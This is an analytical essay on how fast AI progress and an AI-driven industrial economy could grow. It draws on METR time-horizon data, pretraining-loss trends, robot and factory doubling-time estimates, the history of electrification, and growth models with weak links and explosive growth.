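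Any test of these views depends on the starting date. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) measures from the point when an AI capable enough to do AI research begins work at a laboratory. Before that, the speed and depth of human thought limit the pace. Loosemore points out that governments and companies would have far more time to adapt if the first such machine took five years to double its intelligence than if it took two months, although the underlying processes might differ little.

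### Time horizons

Nobody had a useful series of measurements for AI in 2008. One of the best known now comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task and fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

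p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. These are hours of human work, and the model itself may need far fewer.

METR calculated in 2026 that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was down to about 3.6 months in November 2026, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models then had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

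These are mostly tasks that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A closed research loop would require models both to fix programs and to choose research directions, and choosing a direction is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program.

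Figures from inside a laboratory support the same conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these numbers gives a horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, and in October it was less than a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. The calculation is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, but the gap between 2.2 and 27 hours is too large to be a fitting error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from similar data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work. The objection is stronger for the length of the horizon than for its growth rate, since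 doubling times of five months and 3.6 months aren't far apart.

### Pretraining loss

A second measure does not use tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then teach it to reason, write code and follow instructions. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average over all tokens of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero if the text were fully predictable.

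OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the losses of its models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token, e^(−loss), rose only from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. No one had worked out in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

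In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate and in about three years at the old one.

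Most of the break probably has a simpler cause than a runaway loop. OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a plausible explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power that was already available. The earlier data fit this account, since the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The factor of seven is therefore less impressive, because it compares the new pace with a near standstill rather than with normal progress.

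The characteristic timescale, usually estimated as a quantity divided by its rate of change, is also uncertain here. Some of the text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know how high that floor is. If the floor were zero, a loss of 0.76 that falls by 0.156 a year would have a timescale of 4.9 years. With a floor of 0.6, only 0.16 would be left to remove, and the timescale would be one year.

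Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, lists this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) among the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development. Teaching models to reason at length made them far more capable without changing their loss. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up at about the time such models appeared. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress can therefore accelerate because people find a new method, even if AI isn't speeding up AI research.

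### How much of the research AI does

Testing the 2008 argument requires knowing how much AI contributes to improving AI. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results. By October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. If so, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without it. Staff told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant and that fully autonomous work was still the smaller part of its contribution.

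The published evidence for this is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret the evidence. However, OpenAI's account agrees on the main point. People remain central to its research, and agents succeed at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 35% of the work of launching them.

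AI has therefore begun to feed back into AI research, with a moderate effect so far. This stage fits well with Christiano's view that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement, and with Phil's remark that the loop would at first be tied to human work.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters who have seen these numbers still disagree, in part because they forecast different events. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was the estimated speed-up at one laboratory. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, who feared after METR's report that humanity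 could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. On Patel's podcast two weeks later, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

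Most of these forecasts give only an arrival date, which is little help in predicting speed, since a takeoff could begin in 2040 and last three days. But two of them cover both the start of a takeoff and a later stage. Patel's dates put roughly two years between AI that equals the best AI researchers and AI that equals the best experts in everything. The AI Futures Project thinks it quite possible that both will arrive within 2027. Either interval would most likely fall inside the range that Yudkowsky excluded.

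### Comparing the record with the argument

Converting the recent timescales into steps of a 2 GHz processor puts them on his scale.

| Process | Duration | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower edge of the excluded band | 5.8 days | 10^15 |
| Training run for a leading model | about 3 months | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Doubling of METR's time horizon, 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.9 × 10^16 |
| Doubling of METR's time horizon, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.4 × 10^16 |
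| Building a chip factory | 2 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Upper edge of the excluded band | 158 years | 10^19 |

Every process that takes between a week and a century falls in the range that was considered too small a target in the 2008 argument. This is hardly surprising, because people set the pace of most of these processes. Since AI systems began to help with the research, progress has run on a scale of months, as one would expect while human decisions, training runs and new chips still limit its speed.

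Yudkowsky's forecast was for an AI that does its own research, and no laboratory has one, so this record doesn't refute it. The doubling time shrank from 196 days to 3.6 months with people still involved in the research, and it could fall much more sharply once they no longer are. The record is stronger evidence against the slow half of his forecast. For a takeoff to last more than a century from here, progress would have to slow drastically, and METR, though not confident on this point, found no obstacle at Anthropic that seemed likely to stop progress in the next twelve months.

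A takeoff in under a week would require a large further change. If a takeoff means a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, fitting it into 5.8 days takes a doubling every 14 hours, almost 190 times as fast as METR's current figure. Researchers who think a thousand times faster could provide that speedup, but only if they never had to wait for a three-month training run. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, but notes that research on training methods relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Whether a takeoff would last days or months will depend more on how far AI can shorten or avoid those experiments than on any prior over timescales.

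## Factories and robots that build more of themselves

However fast AI software improves, it can change the physical world only as quickly as people or machines can build things. Factories make the parts of other factories, so industry as a whole reproduces itself. Published figures give a rough estimate of how long that takes. If robots could do all the work, US industry could probably double about once a year with today's production methods, instead of once every few decades.

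### Capital divided by reinvested output

Let K be the value of an economy's capital, meaning its machines, buildings and power stations, and let Y be its yearly output. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction w of its capital wears out each year, the capital grows at the rate

(1/K) dK/dt = sY/K − w.

Suppose capital is worth three years of output. With full reinvestment and no wear, the growth rate is 1/3 per year and the capital doubles in 3 × ln(2) ≈ 2.1 years. If the economy invests 25% of its output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% per year, and doubling takes 21 years.

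Cutting investment to a quarter makes the doubling time ten times as long because wear offsets most of the remaining investment. In chain-process terms, a machine that lasts 20 years on average leads to k = 0.25/3 × 20 = 1.67 new ones. If investment fell to 15% of output, k would be 1 and capital would stop growing.

No country reinvests all its output, because people need to consume and there would be no workers to run the extra machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts US consumption at about four-fifths of output and notes that most investment only replaces worn-out capital. He argues that capable robots would end the shortage of workers, because factories could build workers as well as machines.

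### Three stages and a first doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages:

1. AI systems direct human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. Better individual work might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office staff who move to manual jobs might double it again. In total, output might rise about tenfold.
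2. Robots replace the workers. No single robot copies itself, but a network of factories can produce all the parts of more robots and factories.
3. Machines on an atomic scale take over much of the building, because small objects take less time to make.

They expect this to start after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly than that explosion, partly because building millions of robots would take years, while copying a trained AI system is quick.

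Their main estimate of the first robot doubling time divides the value of US manufacturing's physical capital by the value the sector adds each year. In 2022 it had about $5.4 trillion of capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take 2.1 years to produce as much as its capital is worth. If new factories started producing as soon as they were ready, the capital would double in 1.4 years. They think AI management could make this two to four times faster, and settle on a doubling time of a year or less. The estimate leaves out mines, power stations and railways, which would also have to grow.

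Their second estimate asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and replaces six labourers, each earning $40,000 a year, would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to allow for building new factories quickly, shorten it because AI would replace paid designers and managers, and again arrive at about a year. They trust this method less, for good reason. A robot's work is worth a worker's wage only while workers are scarce, and a hundred million robots would push that wage down.

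### Why the doubling time might shrink

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, the same effort produces twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected figures from other industries and expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the middle of that range, and the initial doubling time is one year, the number of robots in the growth equation reaches infinity after 4.3 years.

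Energy would stop the growth first. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots that use 100 watts each, as a human body does. That is a billion times the 100,000 or so humanoids built so far, or 30 doublings. Industry as a whole has less room to grow, because the world already has many steel mills and power stations, and the same 5% of sunlight is only about 550 times the world's present energy use. The last column of the table therefore repeats the calculation for all industry.

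| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | Final doubling time, from 100,000 humanoids | Final doubling time, from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 16 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 3 months |

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they left out other types of capital, and they don't take the fastest results literally. They base their upper limit on speed on animals with brains. Two fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, and rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. From this they conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

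The animals show that complicated machinery can copy itself that quickly, but a fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that plants and yeast have already made, while a robot factory has to start from ore. Algae start from sunlight, air and water and can double in a few hours, but they can't build industrial infrastructure such as power lines.

### A growth rate for the whole supply chain

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Binder, includes the mines and power stations. Government tables record what each of about 400 US industries buys from the others, and further tables list each industry's equipment and how quickly it wears out. Let x be the list of all industries' outputs. The matrix A gives the inputs that each unit of output uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment needed to produce one unit a year. If industry reinvests everything and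 every part of it grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Only one value of g lets every output be positive, and it is the fastest rate that the economy can sustain.

An industry lengthens the doubling time in proportion to the capital it ties up, which can be large even if its product is a small part of other industries' costs. Suppose a machine industry needs capital worth one year of its output, and spends 5% of its revenue on electricity from power stations that need capital worth eight years of their output. Each dollar of yearly machine output then requires 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.4 dollars of capital, and doubling takes 1.4 × ln(2), or about a year. If power stations needed three times as much capital, doubling would take a year and a half.

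Binder adds the real constraints one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 years | 0.50 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.99 years | 0.58 years |
| Construction delays | 1.2 years | 0.73 years |
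| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

These rates apply to an economy already reorganized for growth, in which machinery, for example, has risen from 1% of output to 17%. Binder calculates that if growth started from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

He also regards the figures as conservative, because they assume production methods designed for human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows the methods to change and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Factories wouldn't need offices, and they could use lighter machines that wear out sooner, since there is little reason to build a machine to last 30 years if the economy will be a billion times larger by then. Some old methods would also become attractive again. For example, steel mills in 1947 used more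 workers and less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage if robots are cheap and machinery limits growth.

### Construction time

Binder uses a simple equation to show how delays slow growth. Suppose capital produces new capital at a rate a, but each new piece takes a time τ to start working:

dK/dt = aK(t − τ).

If K grows as e^(gt), this becomes g = ae^(−gτ). The table solves it for a delay of half a year.

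| Rate a (per year) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built one in Shanghai in 168 days. The average delay between using materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders use materials throughout construction. At today's productivity this delay adds a few months, but for much faster industry it would matter more than the machines' productivity. Making machines a hundred times as productive therefore speeds up growth only about eightfold.

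Shrinking a machine can raise a, its output relative to its size. A machine one fifth as long, wide and high weighs 1/125 as much and makes objects 1/125 as heavy, but it can complete each movement in a fifth of the time, so it produces its own weight five times as fast. An engineer commenting on Binder's third post used this argument to estimate a doubling time of five weeks. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't gain speed in this way. The chemical steps in chip-making wouldn't either.

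### Energy, metals and land

According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, generating equipment in an economy that runs on today's solar panels takes 1.6 years to supply all the electricity needed to make more of it. The corresponding time for machine tools is about a month. In Binder's tables, electricity is by far the slowest major industry to reproduce itself.

He then asks how fast a solar power system could reproduce if it were designed only for fast reproduction. His design is a thin plastic film that lasts one year. Making the film takes about 0.10 million joules for each watt it delivers on average, so it generates that much energy in 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours. Adding batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines raises the energy needed to 0.90 million joules per watt, which takes ten days to generate. With the factories and their delays included,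 this system could double every 16 days at best.

This is the most physical calculation in the series because it depends mainly on the mass of each part and the energy needed to make each kilogram. Neither can fall much below known limits, and steel and aluminium production already uses only about twice the theoretical minimum energy. But nobody has built such a system, and it would use a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. The 16-day limit also accounts only for energy, and Binder says that robots and chips might take longer.

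Metals would hardly slow the first few doublings. Miners have used up the richest copper ores, so the copper content of the ore they dig has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and each halving doubles the rock they must dig per tonne of copper. Binder expects that mining a tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment in an economy ten times the size of today's. But mining is a small part of the supply chain, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil would run short much sooner. Doubling the world's capital would use about half to two thirds of the remaining oil, and a fivefold increase would need more than all of it. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, which is too little to last the night, would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

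Land sets a firmer limit. The world uses about 18 trillion watts, and Binder's panels would deliver about 6,000 trillion if they covered all the land on Earth. Power use could therefore double a little over eight times, which would take about eight years if it doubled every year and less than five months if it doubled every 16 days.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that thermodynamic limits rule out explosive growth, because greater efficiency leads people to use more energy in total. This is a good reason to expect growth to stop, but it doesn't show that growth would be slow until then. Eight doublings would multiply energy use by more than 250.

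### Chips and other hard-to-expand parts

Other writers think chips would limit everything else. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, considers AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that capacity to make advanced chips, now growing by 14% a year, would grow by only 17% to 18%, even with humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of about five. Besides the slow steps in making chips and building their factories, he points to the circuit-printing machines, which customers must order 12 to 18 months ahead, and to the one or two years of trial production before enough of the chips work. He calls the estimate a guess based on his experience.

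In reply to a similar objection, Binder (djbinder on the forum) argued that chips make up too little of the necessary capital to matter much, and that the industry could make up for long waits by building more at once. He conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. This is a weakness of his method, because the tables treat each industry as a single unit and so can't show that one supplier makes all the advanced printing machines.

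With a = 1, the delay equation gives a doubling time of 1.6 years for a two-year delay, and 2.9 years if three such delays must follow one another. Long waits alone therefore don't explain growth as slow as the engineer expects. His forecast also requires that suppliers can't expand much, which is plausible for the two or three years he considers. Binder's rate describes an economy that has had time to build more suppliers, so the two estimates could both be right for different periods.

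The importance of chips also depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that one $425,000 server could replace 130 workers. But the estimate he uses for the human brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000, and at the upper end the same server would replace only one or two workers. When he makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years. That is hard to reconcile with what he writes in a later article, that such a cost increase would make no significant difference.

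Precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, are currently the humanoid robot part whose production is hardest to expand. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that their supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times current output. Production of all kinds of robots doubles about every three years. There is little demand yet for more humanoids, since even the leading companies have placed only a handful in pilot projects, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*.

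### How fast solar power grew

Solar power is a useful test because it has grown very fast for a long time and panels produce the energy needed to make more panels. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2010, 230 at the end of 2015 and roughly 2,000 at the end of 2024. Capacity grew fiftyfold in those 14 years, doubling every 2.5 years on average.

Energy would have allowed much faster growth. A panel generates as much energy as it took to make in about a year, so the number of panels could have doubled every eight months if all their electricity had gone into making more. At the actual pace, making new panels took only about 28% of the electricity that existing ones produced. Money, demand and the work of installing panels and connecting them to the grid kept growth below the physical limit.

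The history of solar power also gives reason to be cautious about the expected acceleration. Solar costs fell by 20% with each doubling of production, and 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) applies the same rule to robots. At that rate, costs halve about every three doublings, as in Davidson and Hadshar's middle case. If each halving had doubled the growth rate, the doubling time for solar capacity would have shrunk from two years to about seven months by 2024. Instead, it rose from two years before 2015 to nearly three years afterwards.

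Davidson and Hadshar could correctly reply that the solar industry doesn't reinvest all its output in itself, whereas their robots would. But this means that cheaper production speeds up growth only if someone keeps reinvesting the same share of a rapidly growing output.

### Designs, prices and permission

Physical reasoning works better for factories than for research, because tonnes, joules and machine-hours can be added up. Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a few percentage points.

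The method is weaker when designs change, since the tables describe the factories of 2017. Binder's results range from more than two years with those factories to a few weeks for a solar design that has not been built. The tables also measure most goods in dollars, at prices that a robot economy would change radically, so Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. A participant in the forum discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* also suggests that deciding what to build and checking the results could take longer than building it.

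The tables also don't show whether people would allow the construction. Binder argues that regulation would slow it but probably not stop it, because the factories would move to the next state or country. He compares sceptics to William Leahy, the US admiral who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Leahy was wrong about physics that others had already measured, whereas nobody has yet measured a factory system that runs without people. The chain reaction in a bomb also ends in about a millionth of a second, before anyone can intervene, while a doubling time of a year would leave governments time to pass laws. However, a country that held back for two years while a rival went ahead would end up with a quarter of the rival's output.

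## Electricity, computers and AI in the wider economy

Binder's fastest growth rates apply to an economy already rebuilt around robots. Electrification shows how long that kind of rebuilding can take, even when the technology works and makes money. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory was running machines on it a year later, but productivity in American factories grew slowly until about 1919. Economists disagree about whether AI will follow a similar course or speed up growth as no earlier technology has.

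### Why factories had to change shape

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories used power before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

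At first, factory owners replaced only the engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this change saved little.

The larger savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through the factory. Moving materials had taken more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Buildings could also be lighter, because they no longer had to support heavy shafts. But owners had to redesign their factories to get these savings. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David gave this as the reason for the delay (David, 1990).

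| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors took over almost half of factory power, while output per hour grew by only 1.2% a year. In the next decade they took over about another quarter, and output per hour grew by 5.6% a year. The spread of electric motors was therefore a poor guide to productivity growth.

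David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that owners waited mainly because it didn't pay to scrap old factories that still worked. This can't be the whole explanation, because by Devine's figures the capital in American manufacturing tripled between 1899 and 1919, so by 1919 about two thirds of it was less than twenty years old. David and Wright also point out that electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large power stations began to supply whole regions. Even then, many owners used one motor to drive a group of machines.

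Damron's records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina show other obstacles. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid was still small.

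Some historians doubt that electricity caused the productivity surge of the 1920s. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023) quotes the economist Richard Langlois, who notes that productivity grew in many sectors at once and gives more credit to America's willingness to let new firms and methods displace old ones. David and Wright treat the same broad growth as evidence for electricity, because nearly every industry could use it. Since broad growth fits both explanations, Damron's finding that electrified factories became more productive than the others is better evidence for electricity, though it doesn't show how much of the national surge electricity caused. In the estimates he cites, electricity accounts for a quarter to a half of the productivity growth in manufacturing.

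The surge was also much weaker outside factories. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, rose by 76% in manufacturing during the 1920s, but by only 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% on farms.

Computers spread with a similar lag. Computing and office machines supplied less than 2% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and about 18% by 1992, yet productivity growth had fallen to historic lows. David (1989) observed that in 1900 people could likewise have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, then slowed again about ten years later. David and Wright had warned against using the comparison to predict when gains would arrive. They thought the history of electricity showed it was too early to be disappointed in computers,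 but said it couldn't show that a surge in productivity had to come.

### The last tenth of a job

The simplest reason why a fast technology can have a small effect is that it speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a job takes ten hours and a machine makes nine of them instant. The last hour still takes an hour, so the job runs ten times faster, and no further improvement to the machine's part can make it faster than that. If a share p of the job becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

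1/(1 − p + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the job that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a machine does 90% of a job 100 times faster, the whole job gets done about 9 times faster. Making the machine infinitely fast would raise that only to 10 times, because the other 10% of the job still takes as long as before. Extending the machine to 99% of the job raises the limit to 100 times. The same arithmetic applies to AI research when AI speeds up the thinking but not the experiments.

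An economy can adjust in more ways than a single job can. People can buy more of what machines make cheaply and less of other things, and workers whose tasks disappear can move to the tasks that remain. How much this helps depends on how easily one kind of output can replace another.

### Weak links

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. They showed that growth could stay steady even with nearly complete automation, if the remaining tasks were essential. Automated goods become cheap, and spending shifts to what machines can't do. Televisions, for example, get cheaper while childcare gets more expensive. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase of Jones's quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). But their model allowed growth to explode if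 AI automated every task in both production and research.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. Computers do the calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to choose which calculations to do. Jones calls remaining tasks like this one weak links.

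Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure the effect of weak links by using ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over in the American economy. In their model, that share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while the share of income that went to the owners of capital rose only from 35% to 42%. Weak links would produce this pattern, because automated tasks became cheaper as they spread. They call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and the results depend heavily on it. By their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the figure falls to 0.1.

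Their formula for the static effect of automation is short. Let u be the share of the economy that automation doesn't reach, and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the automated tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

u^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would therefore make the country only about 2% richer.

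This calculation leaves out the workers and machines that automation frees. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes −1/(1−σ), which multiplies the gain by another factor of 1/u. With σ = 0, output grows by a factor of 1/u, the same limit as for the ten-hour job. The table shows how much this move matters, assuming that resources are split equally among tasks at the start.

| Share automated | σ = 0.3, freed resources not reused | σ = 0.3, freed resources reused | σ = 0.5, freed resources reused |
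|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use one third as a rough figure for the share of work that people could do remotely on a computer. The small gain they estimate for this case, a little under a fifth, is best read as a short-run figure, since many office workers would find other work over a few decades.

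They also built a model in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% in 2030 and nears 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

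These numbers are preliminary. A February talk on the paper at Markus' Academy (2026) put explosive growth about 75 years away. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, but predicts that growth will be at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

### The case for explosive growth

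Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive if world output rises in one year to at least 30% above its previous peak. At that pace, output would double every 2.6 years. Erdil doubts that AI software could cause an explosion by itself, but thinks AI workers throughout the economy might.

The argument starts from the same evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by a factor of about 2^0.32, or 1.25. With returns that low, research alone can't sustain accelerating growth. But if AI can do people's jobs, money can also buy more workers. With the same technology, doubling all the workers and machines would roughly double output, and doubling research effort as well would eventually raise output by another 25%. Each doubling of inputs would therefore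 multiply output by about 2.5. Reinvesting that output could more than double the inputs in the next round, so growth would accelerate.

Growth accelerates as long as doubling the number of workers and machines raises output by at least 60%, so the conclusion doesn't require output to double. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* objects that growth models of this type behave completely differently if one number is slightly above or below 1. That is true of the simplest versions, but here growth accelerates anywhere between 60% and 100%, which is a fairly wide range. The paper's other objection is stronger, because the figure of 0.32 comes from an economy with human researchers and nobody knows whether it would hold with billions of artificial ones.

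Growth might also explode without any new technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which cost about $15,000 a year at 2023 prices. Investing 20% of output would then be enough for growth of 30% a year. If a brain needs ten times as many calculations, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. This estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies, but also the fall in computing prices, which were halving about every two and a half years.

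Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and people's preference for human service. They judge five unlikely to prevent explosive growth and four very unlikely. Still, five independent obstacles, each with a 13% chance of preventing explosive growth, would together have about a 50% chance of preventing it. Erdil and Besiroglu think the combined risk is lower because the obstacles are linked, since very capable AI would make all of them easier to overcome. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all the work people do. They consider high confidence unjustified in either direction, and a probability below 20% unreasonably low.

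### What separates the two sides

Economists and AI optimists disagree about how soon AI can do the last essential tasks, if it ever can. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to weak links, but both sides accept that weak links slow growth, and growth explodes in both models once machines can do everything.

Suppose machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year and become infinitely productive at them, while people move to the remaining tasks. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5.

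| Year | Tasks left to people at the start | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% |
| 51 | 50% | 4% |
| 81 | 20% | 11% |
| 91 | 10% | 23% |
| 96 | 5% | 56% |
| 100 | 1% | unlimited |

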